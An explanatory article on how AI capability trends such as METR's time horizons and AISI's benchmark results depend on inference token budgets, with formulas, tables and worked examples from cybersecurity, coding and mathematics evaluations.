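# Extrapolating AI capability trends when scores depend on inference spending

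## What is a capability trend, and where does spending enter it?

A capability trend is a line fitted to the measured performance of successive AI models. Forecasters extend such lines to estimate when models will reach a given level of ability, such as being able to complete a software project that takes a programmer a month. Many leading AI developers have also committed to using capability measurements to decide which safeguards their systems need, as Kwa, West and colleagues note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

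Until about 2024, plotting a capability trend required only each model's score and release date. Now the amount of computation a model may use during the test also matters. Models often score higher when they can use more, so the trend line depends partly on how much the evaluators were willing to spend.

### Tokens, agents and budgets

A large language model is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Its developer pays for training before release, and each later use of the model, called inference, also costs money. Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Companies that sell access to models charge by the token, usually more for the tokens a model writes than for those it reads. Inference spending is the number of tokens or dollars used to run a trained model on a task. Researchers who measure it as computation call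 it test-time compute. For example, a run that uses two million tokens at an average price of $5 per million has an inference spending of $10.

With early models, there was little choice about how much to spend on inference. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, wrote a reply to a prompt, and the reply's length more or less determined the cost. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, from 2024, write out a chain of intermediate steps before they answer, which may run to many thousands of tokens.

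Agents use even more. An agent is a model inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, manages its memory and runs it step by step. Kwa and colleagues used a simple scaffold called Modular for most of their models. The model writes one command, the scaffold executes it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits an answer or the run reaches a preset usage limit. The model retains nothing between steps, so a scaffold normally sends it the record of the run so far at each step. In a run of several hundred steps, whoever runs the agent therefore pays for the same text many times, though often at a discount.

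The usage limit is an example of a budget, the cap that an evaluator puts on spending per task. A model may spend less than its budget, for example by submitting its answer after using $3 of an available $100. Another model may reach the cap one step short of a working solution, and the evaluator then records a failure.

### Drawing the line

To make a trend line, a forecaster picks a measure, takes the best model available at each date, fits a curve through those models' scores, and extends the curve past the last of them. Restricting the fit to the best models keeps small or cheap releases from dragging the line down. If the measure grows by a constant factor per year, its logarithm rises in a straight line, and the whole trend comes down to a starting level and a doubling time:

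H(d) = H₀ · 2^((d − d₀)/D)

H(d) is the level at date d, H₀ is the level at the starting date d₀, and D is the doubling time. The time from d₀ until the level reaches a target H* is D · log₂(H*/H₀).

Kwa and colleagues work this through for o1, whose measured level was 39 minutes on the scale described below. Their target was 167 hours, a month of human work. That is 257 times as long, or about eight doublings, which at 218 days each would take about 4.8 years from o1's release. If o1's true level is half the measured one, the date is about 0.6 years later. If the doubling time is twice as long, the date is another 4.8 years later. In its plain-language announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR uses the same reasoning to estimate that a tenfold error in level would shift the date by only about two years in either direction. Large errors in measured capability can therefore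 have little effect on long-range forecasts of this kind, provided the errors are the same size throughout.

A more recent worked example is *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a study of how AI coding agents affect the software business. It fits one straight line to the logarithms of the best models' levels since 2019 and another to those since 2023, then extends both to 8 hours (a workday), 40 hours (a work week), 167 hours (a work month) and 2,000 hours (a work year). Its uncertainty bands come from resampling the models 10,000 times, so they reflect which models happen to be in the sample but not uncertainty about the test itself. The study describes its dates as extrapolations that hold if the trend continues, and this method can support little more than that.

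### How METR measures a time horizon

Most of this debate is about a trend built by METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model has a given chance of completing, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured in human working time, and METR estimates the chance of success from a fitted curve.

Kwa and colleagues began by assembling 170 tasks that a program can score, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes about nine minutes, and speeding up a financial backtesting tool with custom graphics-processor code takes eight hours.

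Next, researchers time skilled people on the tasks. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours, by professionals with about five years of experience on average. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts. Researchers estimated the lengths of 21 tasks that had no timing. The professionals were new to each task, so a "two-hour task" is one that takes a capable newcomer two hours. People who already know the work can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues gave contractors some real issues from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it.

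The AI agents then attempt each task several times, about eight in the original study. METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that later evaluations use six runs per task, each with a token limit and a time limit. Every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, a threshold based on human performance determines which scores count as successes.

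For each model separately, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

In this formula, t is the human time for the task, p is the predicted chance of success, and h and β come from the fit. When t equals h, p is 1/2 for any β, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β describes how sharply success falls off around that point. Closely similar tasks form families, and each task is weighted by one over the square root of its family's size, so that twenty variants of one puzzle do not dominate the result.

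Horizons at other levels of reliability come from solving the same equation for t:

horizon at reliability p = h · (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

A model with h = 120 minutes and β = 1 has a 50% horizon of two hours. For 80% reliability, 1/p − 1 is 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so its 80% horizon is 120 × 0.25 = 30 minutes. On an eight-hour task, which is four times h, its predicted success rate is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. With a shallower slope of β = 0.5, the 80% horizon would drop to 7.5 minutes and the 50% horizon would stay at two hours. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes between roughly 0.8 and 1.

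A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. In an independent statistical reanalysis, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out that the method ignores the time AIs take. It also ignores how much they spend. The formula uses human completion times and the model's successes and failures, but not the number of tokens behind each success. Two models could therefore both have two-hour horizons even if one spent a hundred times as much per task as the other.

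A model's chance of success can vary widely from task to task, even when the tasks are about as long as its 50% horizon. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on around a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The curve is a simplification, and its faults show most in the strongest models. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR recalculated the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 after counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The horizon *fell* from 12 hours to 9, because without those failures the fitted curve was steeper and crossed 50% at a shorter task length. METR considers the selection of tasks a larger source of error than the choice of curve, and one that often changes the estimate by a factor of two in either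 direction.

Nguyen and Fithian also found that tasks taking humans between 2 and 30 minutes hardly get more difficult for AIs as the human time increases, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Equal distances on the plot therefore need not represent equal progress. They do not challenge the exponential growth. The horizons are estimated without using release dates, and the straight line appears only when the estimates are plotted against those dates.

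### Three versions, several doubling times

In the March 2025 study, the 50% horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. The o3 result comes from a later revision of the paper. The fitted doubling time was 207 days (about seven months), with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. If that trend continued, horizons would reach one month around mid-2029.

METR released a revised suite, Time Horizon 1.1, in January 2026. It dropped 15 tasks and added 73, for a total of 228, and more than doubled the number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Only 5 of those 31 had human timings; the lengths of the others were estimates. METR ran 14 models again on the new suite and compared the trends. The doubling time depends on the suite and, much more, on where the fit begins:

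| First models in the fit | Time Horizon 1 (170 tasks) | Time Horizon 1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The agreement in the top row is weaker than it looks because METR reused its old estimates for models from before 2023 instead of running those models on the new tasks. In the fits that start in 2023, the new suite lowered the horizons of two early versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. METR attributes these changes to the added tasks, which probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Changing the test therefore shortened the measured doubling time by a fifth, even though the models were much the same.

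These differences become large within a year. A five-hour horizon grows in twelve months to 18 hours if the doubling time is 196 days, 35 hours if it is 131 days, and 87 hours if it is 89 days. Cotra (2026) describes choosing between faster and slower trends in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 the best measured model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra forecast 24 hours because recent growth looked faster. By early March the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after its predecessor, was already about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The new estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite had few tasks left that were hard enough to separate the best models, and by May METR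 was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The third version followed on November 20, 2026, with a headline doubling time of about 3.6 months, close to a tenfold increase per year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented it as part of METR's evidence on whether public models could speed up AI research. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment. In one exercise they designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The new doubling time, about 110 days, is about half the original, but it falls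 between the 131 and 89 days that Time Horizon 1.1 gave for recent models. Because the tasks and the models in the fit also changed between versions, the drop from seven months to 3.6 is not a clean measurement of acceleration.

Errors in human timing seem to have little effect on the slope of the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in task lengths through the whole calculation. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people changed the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Mistiming a task affects every model that attempts it, so much of the error cancels when models are compared. The effects of spending may not cancel in this way, because each model has its own runs and token use, and extra spending may affect each model's score differently.

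### One point from each curve

Let x be the most an evaluator lets a model spend per task, and let s(x) be the model's score under that cap with a given scaffold. The function s is the model's accuracy–cost curve. If the model has no information about the cap, raising x cannot lower its average score, because runs that finished under the old cap are unaffected and runs that the old cap cut short can continue and may succeed. The size of the gain depends on the model and the task.

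Kwa and colleagues' analysis of failed runs suggests why the benefit of a larger budget should depend on the model. Of 31 failures by a 2023 version of GPT-4, 12 came from repeating an action that had already failed, and a larger budget would mostly have paid for more repetition. Only 2 of 32 failures by o1 were of that kind. Half of o1's failures came from giving up too early, and raising the spending cap doesn't fix that unless the scaffold pushes the model to continue. The samples are small, and nobody reran the failures with more money, but they show that a model can waste its budget or leave it unused, and that the balance between the two shifted from one model to the other.

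A time horizon has a similar curve. The successes and failures at each value of x determine a horizon h(x). A published horizon is the point on that curve at the x the evaluator allowed.

The amount an evaluator spends can change the trend they find. Suppose this year's model has a horizon of 60 minutes at $1 per task and 120 minutes at $10, and next year's model reaches 120 minutes at $1 and 480 minutes at $10. An evaluator who always allows $1 finds one doubling in the year, while one who always allows $10 finds two, a doubling time of six months. Both have measured a fixed-spending trend, the change in the score reachable at a constant budget. A third evaluator, who allows $1 this year and $10 the next because the newer model can make use of it, finds three doublings and reports a doubling time of four months. A fourth could instead measure a fixed-score trend, the change in the lowest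 cost of reaching a constant score, and would find that the cost of a 120-minute horizon falls from $10 to $1 per task.

All four measured correctly, and the models and their curves are the same in each case. A plot of horizons against release dates shows one point from each curve, and the reader cannot tell which point the evaluator chose or whether the choice was the same for every model.

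## How does a benchmark score rise with spending, and where does it level off?

To trace a model's full accuracy–cost curve, evaluators have to run it far past the usual limits and record when each success occurs. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest attempt so far. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, and allowed 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. Larger budgets raised scores a lot on some benchmarks and hardly at all on others, and some of the curves were flat more because of the test's rules than because of the models.

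### The experiment

The main experiment compares six models, three successive releases from each of two companies: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. The oldest came out in May 2025 and the newest in March 2026. All six attempted the same five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench: 86 technical jobs done through a command line, with a cap of 10 million tokens.
- SWE-Bench Pro: 100 changes to real software projects, with a cap of 30 million.
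- FrontierMath: 12 expert-level mathematics problems, with a cap of 10 million.
- HealthBench Hard: 100 medical conversations, scored against rubrics that doctors wrote, with a cap of 10 million.
- Humanity's Last Exam: 100 difficult questions from many academic fields, with a cap of 5 million.

McFadyen and colleagues also reused results from two cybersecurity tests. One is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must find a string hidden behind a security weakness. Ten models attempted these tasks with up to 50 million tokens per run. The other, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which five models attempted with up to 100 million tokens.

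A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so a long run would normally end when it reached that limit. Here, whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarized the earlier part and continued from the summary. Models could also submit up to 999 answers per run. To stop them from repeating themselves, a second model ended the run if three or more submissions in a row meant the same thing.

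Each model made ten attempts at every task in the main experiment. In five, the model was told only that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether the answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, how many points it earned), and the run ended at the first fully correct answer.

### The cumulative curve and its slope

For run i, let sᵢ be the best score the run ever earns, and let κᵢ be the number of tokens it has used when it first earns that score. The run's curve is

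Sᵢ(t) = sᵢ if κᵢ ≤ t, and 0 otherwise.

The cumulative curve is the average of Sᵢ(t) over all runs. On a benchmark with right and wrong answers, its height at t is the share of runs that submitted a correct answer within t tokens, counting both the tokens the model reads and those it writes. One long run therefore also gives a result for every smaller budget. If it succeeds after three million tokens, it counts as a failure at two million and a success at four million. The curve never falls, because a later mistake does not cancel an earlier correct answer.

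To judge whether a curve has levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measure its slope over the last doubling before the cap:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y is the height of the cumulative curve in percentage points, and g is the gain per tenfold increase in tokens at the current rate. They treat a curve as flat if g is below 1. The second half of the budget doubles the tokens, and log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, so a curve counts as still rising if that half adds at least about 0.3 points. For example, a score that rises from 60% at five million tokens to 60.5% at ten million counts as still rising, because g is about 1.7.

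That threshold is low, and on small benchmarks a curve can pass it by chance. Each FrontierMath curve is based on 60 runs of one model in one feedback condition, so a single late success adds 1.7 points and gives a slope of 5.5. A "flat" result is more informative on FrontierMath, because it means that no run succeeded in the second half of the budget.

### Gains beyond the usual budgets

The gain from a larger budget depends on the starting budget. McFadyen and colleagues took the usual limits for three benchmarks from published reports. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro limit time or the number of steps, so for these they checked how many tokens their own runs had used on reaching the published limit. The table shows gains from the upper end of the usual range, and its last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in budget.

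| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Average gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | about 6 |
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | about 9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | about 1 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | about 0.1 |

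The two gains of about 12 points are averages over models that differed widely, with a spread of 10 to 11 points around each.

McFadyen and colleagues describe both software benchmarks as having little headroom. For TerminalBench, that is mostly because the study raised the budget by only 37%, from 7.3 million to ten million tokens. TerminalBench scores were rising almost as fast per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath scores, although an estimate from such a narrow range is rough. HealthBench scores, by contrast, hardly rose with several hundred times the usual budget.

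The slopes at the cap are consistent with this reading. All six models were still improving at the cap on TerminalBench, as were all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving to larger budgets. On Humanity's Last Exam, no curve went flat before the usual 64,000 tokens. Without feedback, though, all six curves except Opus 4.6's went flat before five million. SWE-Bench Pro showed no clear pattern. Every HealthBench curve was flat within the usual 16,000 tokens.

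McFadyen and colleagues also reviewed 61 sources that report results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, Brown argues that single scores hide trends in both capability and safety, and that evaluators should plot performance against compute instead.

### Cyberattacks: a steady gain per doubling

*Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, by AISI and the security company Irregular, reports that success rates on capture-the-flag tasks rise roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used. Each doubling of the budget adds about the same number of percentage points, so each further gain of that size costs twice as much as the last. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Older models gained less from the extra tokens than those released around November 2025. The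 runs still cost only about $10 on average and less than $60 at most.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by its cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Cost per success is very high at small budgets, where almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again as money goes into runs that have already gone wrong. The low point is a sensible place to stop for someone who wants results cheaply, but it is a poor test for a plateau. If doubling the budget raises success from 30% to 35% and nearly doubles the cost, cost per success rises sharply even though the model is still solving tasks it could not solve before.

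AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* applies the same approach to longer attacks. It compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Progress again rose with the logarithm of tokens, and AISI saw no plateau. Increasing the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%.

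Newer models made a larger difference. At a fixed 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in eighteen months. The best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps. AISI estimates that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack. On the industrial system, the most recent models averaged only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps.

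McFadyen and colleagues' slope test gives more mixed results on the company network. Three of their five models were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the oldest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, Claude Mythos Preview, were not. Each model had five runs of 32 steps, so one more step in one run would have added 0.6 points, enough to count as rising. Both curves had therefore practically stopped. Sonnet 4.5 was stuck at a low score, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps and had little left to gain. AISI later reported that this version of Mythos Preview finished the whole attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Once a model regularly reaches the last step, its curve flattens regardless of what it could do on a harder network.

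### Why a curve goes flat

Many runs in the main experiment stopped long before the cap. Without feedback, the repetition check ended 92% of runs on SWE-Bench Pro, 94% on FrontierMath and all runs on HealthBench. HealthBench's flat curve therefore doesn't show that models gain nothing from working through ten million tokens, because they started repeating themselves well before that point. A different scaffold might have produced better results. On TerminalBench, by contrast, 34% of runs without feedback used the whole budget, which is consistent with curves that were still rising.

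Evaluators can also divide the same number of tokens among several independent runs and count a task as solved if any run succeeds. McFadyen and colleagues compared one run at the full token cap with ten runs at a tenth of it. The split added about 3 points on FrontierMath and SWE-Bench Pro and 6 on TerminalBench. It raised the score on Humanity's Last Exam from 42% to 61%. HealthBench, which had the flattest curve in the study, gained the most, rising from 50% to 78%.

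Part of that HealthBench gain is probably noise. An AI judge scored the answers, and its scores scattered widely around those of two stronger judges. A task counts as solved if the best of ten runs clears a threshold, which favours runs that the judge happened to overrate. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out, but that applies to an average, not to the best of ten runs. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same judge wrongly accepted only 1 of 2,186 incorrect answers, so the gain there is much more reliable.

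Newer models tended to gain less from separate runs on all five benchmarks, and on FrontierMath the three newest did worse with ten short runs than with one long one. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, let agents share their findings in a common folder instead of working independently. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles, a team of these agents solved as many tasks as four times as many agents working alone. Independent agents could do better when compute was limited or when there was no clear measure of progress.

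Akata (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied the set-up of a coding agent on four scientific tasks. The information given to the agent affected results more than the time limit or the size of the model did, and extra time helped only when the agent had enough information or a capable enough model. About 54% of the variation in results came from differences between repeated runs of the same set-up, so a curve drawn from a few runs can rise or flatten by chance. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the configuration of the computing environment alone can move coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models on a leaderboard.

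Some plateaus may come from training. In *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, Tillman (2026) points out that a model learns to reason at length by practising on tasks, each with its own limit on computation. If a model never worked with more than 100,000 tokens in training, letting it use a million at inference may not help. Tillman thinks this was true of early reasoning models such as o1, and that developers learned to get past the limit only within the last year, perhaps just in some fields.

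Tillman calls improvement beyond the training range "compute extrapolation" and measures it from N, the amount of computation per task below which 99% of the training compute was spent. Its ceiling is the multiple of N at which performance stops rising. Its slope compares the gains beyond N with those the curve below N would predict. A slope of 1 means the curve continues unchanged, and a slope of 0 means performance stops rising at N. This account would explain why older models levelled off earlier on FrontierMath, but outsiders can't check it because developers don't publish how much computation their models use per training task.

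### Being told whether an answer is right

Repeated submissions raised scores on every benchmark in the main experiment, by 6 points from first submission to last on FrontierMath, 10 on TerminalBench, 14 on both HealthBench and SWE-Bench Pro, and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. On FrontierMath and HealthBench, 90% of the gain came within three submissions, while on Humanity's Last Exam it took 12 or 13. Because HealthBench's gain came so early, its curve is flat beyond 16,000 tokens even though repeated submissions raised its score.

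On that exam, much of the gain depended on feedback. Later submissions added 25 points when the model was told whether each answer was right and 9 when it was not. The larger token budget added 15.5 points with feedback and 8.3 without. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, on which feedback could have let a model find the answer by elimination. On SWE-Bench Pro, the effect of feedback was smaller but still statistically significant, with gains of 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, they found no significant effect on whether a run eventually succeeded.

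Even in the runs without feedback, the answer key helped the model, which got credit if any of its submissions was right. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last submission, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one, and did not fall on SWE-Bench Pro. In a small pilot, using a language model to pick the best submission recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

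The curves with feedback are therefore most realistic for work that a program can check, such as code or formal proofs. For a medical question without a known answer, a user would gain less from the same number of tokens.

### MirrorCode: budgets of a billion tokens

Reproducing an existing program's exact behaviour is an example of work that can be checked. In *MirrorCode*, a benchmark that the research organisation Epoch AI built with METR, an agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The agent can run the original, read its documentation and test its own version against visible examples any number of times, so it gets feedback throughout. On average, 34% of the tests stay hidden until the end so that the agent cannot pass by memorising the expected outputs. A task counts as solved only if the new program passes every test.

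Many coding benchmarks limit inference spending to about $1 to $10 per task. The original MirrorCode study gave each attempt a budget of one billion tokens, except on the largest programs. The current leaderboard allows 10 billion tokens and seven days. The study also used a different selection of tasks, and Epoch AI warns against comparing its scores with those on the leaderboard. A run on one of the largest programs lasted 19 days and cost $2,600.

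Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch AI estimates that a human engineer working without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. A $10 limit would have stopped the run at 4% of that cost. The best versions of gotree passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, which is strictly a failure, but Epoch AI considers them near-perfect. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the study as reporting that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and 4 more had a run above 99%.

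The models had probably seen some of the original code in training. But they rebuilt several programs for which Epoch AI's screening found no sign of memorisation, and failed on some for which it did. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though it may have raised some scores.

### What newer models do better

When a newer model scores higher at a large budget, it may be solving new tasks, solving the old ones more often, or solving them with fewer tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the three separately:

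- Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two independent runs, which rules out a single lucky success. They call these tasks unlocked.
- Reliability is the share of runs that succeed on the tasks a model has unlocked.
- Efficiency is the number of output tokens a model needs to solve an unlocked task.

For each benchmark they fit a regression of the form

outcome = α + β₁·g + β₂·π + β₃·g·π + error

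where g is the model's release date, scaled so that the oldest and newest models are one unit apart, and π is how often other models solve the task (for efficiency, how often all the models do). The coefficient β₁ is then the estimated change from the oldest model to the newest on a task of average difficulty, and β₃ captures whether that change is larger on easy or hard tasks. For efficiency the outcome is the logarithm of the token count, which the table converts into percentages.

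| Benchmark | Reach (points) | Reliability (points) | Tokens per solved task | Same, on tasks every model solves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture the flag | +49 | +22 | −75% | −60% |
| TerminalBench | +25 | +15 | −33% | −39% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% | −22% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change | too few tasks |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +19 | +22 | no clear change | no clear change |
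| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% | −37% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks. On three of them (capture the flag, FrontierMath and TerminalBench), it improved significantly more on hard tasks than on easy ones. Reliability improved on five of the six.

Newer models unlock harder tasks, which tend to take more tokens, and this could hide real savings on any given task. McFadyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on only the tasks that every model had unlocked, and the last column shows the results. These tasks included 27 of the 71 capture-the-flag tasks and 50 of the 86 on TerminalBench. The savings changed in size but remained on all four benchmarks that had shown them. Only four FrontierMath problems qualified, too few for an estimate.

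McFadyen and colleagues conclude that progress came mainly from reach and reliability rather than efficiency. This is fair as a claim about consistency, since efficiency improved on fewer benchmarks. It is weaker as a claim about size, because percentage points and token counts have no common scale, and a 60% reduction in tokens within a year on identical tasks is large. A token cap also makes the categories overlap. If a model needs 15 million tokens for a task and the cap is 10 million, a successor that needs half as many will solve it, and this efficiency gain will count as reach. The overlap probably matters most on TerminalBench, where many runs hit the cap.

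On capture the flag, FrontierMath and TerminalBench, newer models also tended to gain more from each tenfold increase in tokens, so their lead over older models was wider at large budgets than at small ones. On the other three benchmarks, this gain correlated only weakly with release date.

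## How far do time-horizon estimates move with the budget and the scaffold?

On cybersecurity tasks, raising a low token budget has multiplied measured time horizons by three to seven. On METR's software tasks, which already have larger budgets, raising them further has made little difference, at least for models released up to late 2025. A possible explanation for both results is that longer tasks need more tokens, so a token cap causes failures on the longest tasks first.

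### Longer tasks need more tokens

AISI's *More compute, more capability* compares the tokens an agent needs for a task with the time the task takes a skilled person. For each task, AISI took the fewest tokens with which any tested agent had succeeded. The data cover 211 of METR's software tasks, which 20 models attempted, and 78 of AISI's own capture-the-flag tasks, which 11 models attempted. Across both sets the relationship is a power law:

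tokens needed = c · t^a

Here t is the human time, c is a constant, and AISI puts the exponent a at roughly 0.7 to 1.0. A task that takes humans twice as long therefore needs about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens.

AISI's illustrations suggest a steeper relationship. It says a one-minute task takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions, and a week of work billions. An hour is 60 times as long as a minute, so if the tokens grow a thousandfold, the exponent is about 1.7. The illustrations may be imprecise, or AISI may have fitted human time as a function of tokens, in which case the exponent for tokens would be between 1 and 1.4. AISI has not yet published its full analysis.

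The exponent determines how much longer tasks can get when the budget grows. If the budget grows 20-fold, the length of the longest task that typically fits within it grows 20-fold with an exponent of 1, about 70-fold with 0.7, and about 8-fold with 1.4.

The fitted line is rough for other reasons too. Individual tasks scatter widely around it. It describes the success that used the fewest tokens across all agents, and a particular model will usually need more. It also leaves out tasks that nobody solved, including any that needed more tokens than the evaluators allowed, which probably makes the line too shallow for the longest tasks. But the general pattern is plausible. AISI points out that even the most token-efficient successful runs use more tokens on longer tasks, which suggests that the work itself requires them and that waste doesn't fully explain the increase. For example, AISI here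 estimates that The Last Ones, a simulated network attack, would take an expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with a budget below 30 million tokens, or 1.5 million per human hour.

### What a cap does to one model

Suppose a model with unlimited tokens solves a task of t hours with probability 1/(1 + t/8), so that its 50% horizon is eight hours. Suppose also that the median run needs one million tokens per human hour, and that the natural logarithm of the need varies around its median with a standard deviation of 1. About two thirds of runs then need between 0.4 and 2.7 times the median. If the evaluator allows B million tokens, and the need does not depend on whether the model would eventually succeed, the measured success rate is

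p(t) = Φ(ln(B/t)) / (1 + t/8)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The numerator is the chance that the run fits the cap, and the rest is the model's success rate without one.

| Task length | Success without a cap | Success with 50 million tokens | Success with 2.5 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 94% | 94% | 89% |
| 1 hour | 89% | 89% | 73% |
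| 2 hours | 80% | 80% | 47% |
| 4 hours | 67% | 66% | 21% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 48% | 6% |

Cutting the token cap from 50 million to 2.5 million, with no change to the model, lowers its score by 5 points on half-hour tasks and 44 points on eight-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon falls from 7.5 hours to 1.9 hours. The 80% horizon falls less, from two hours to about 47 minutes, because it lies among shorter tasks, which more often fit within the cap.

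A cap also limits how high any model can score. With 2.5 million tokens, even a model that could eventually solve every task would have a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours in this example, because half of its runs on longer tasks would run out of tokens. To do better, it would have to use fewer tokens per task.

### Cyber horizons at small and large budgets

AISI normally measures cyber horizons with a cap of 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple scaffold. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* says the cap keeps results comparable over time but understates what the best models can do. It also shows how to word such a result: with 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on similar cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

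In *More compute, more capability*, AISI recalculated the 80% horizons at other budgets by applying different token cut-offs to its runs. One recent model's horizon rose from about 40 minutes at 2.5 million tokens to about four hours at 50 million. At the frontier, the horizon rose from roughly two hours to 14.

These increases are larger than in the worked example, where the 80% horizon grew only 2.6-fold over the same range. The real models may have needed more tokens per hour of human work, or may have been less limited by ability. The method of calculation may also contribute, because cutting off a long run after the fact can understate what the same model would do under a real cap. A model told it has only 2.5 million tokens can work economically and submit early, whereas a model with a large allowance has no need to.

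The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, found a similar effect when it applied METR's method to 291 offensive security tasks, with ten professional security experts taking part. OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had a 50% horizon of 3.1 hours with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million.

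| Model and reliability | Budget (tokens) | Horizon | Growth per doubling of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| One recent model, 80% | 2.5 → 50 million | 40 minutes → 4 hours | about 1.5× |
| Frontier, 80% | 2.5 → 50 million | 2 → 14 hours | about 1.6× |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, 50% | 2 → 10 million | 3.1 → 10.5 hours | about 1.7× |

The Lyptus figure probably overstates the effect of the extra tokens. According to *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, Lyptus reran only the tasks that GPT-5.3 Codex had failed. The earlier successes, including lucky ones, still counted, so retrying the failures would raise the success rate even if the extra tokens had no effect.

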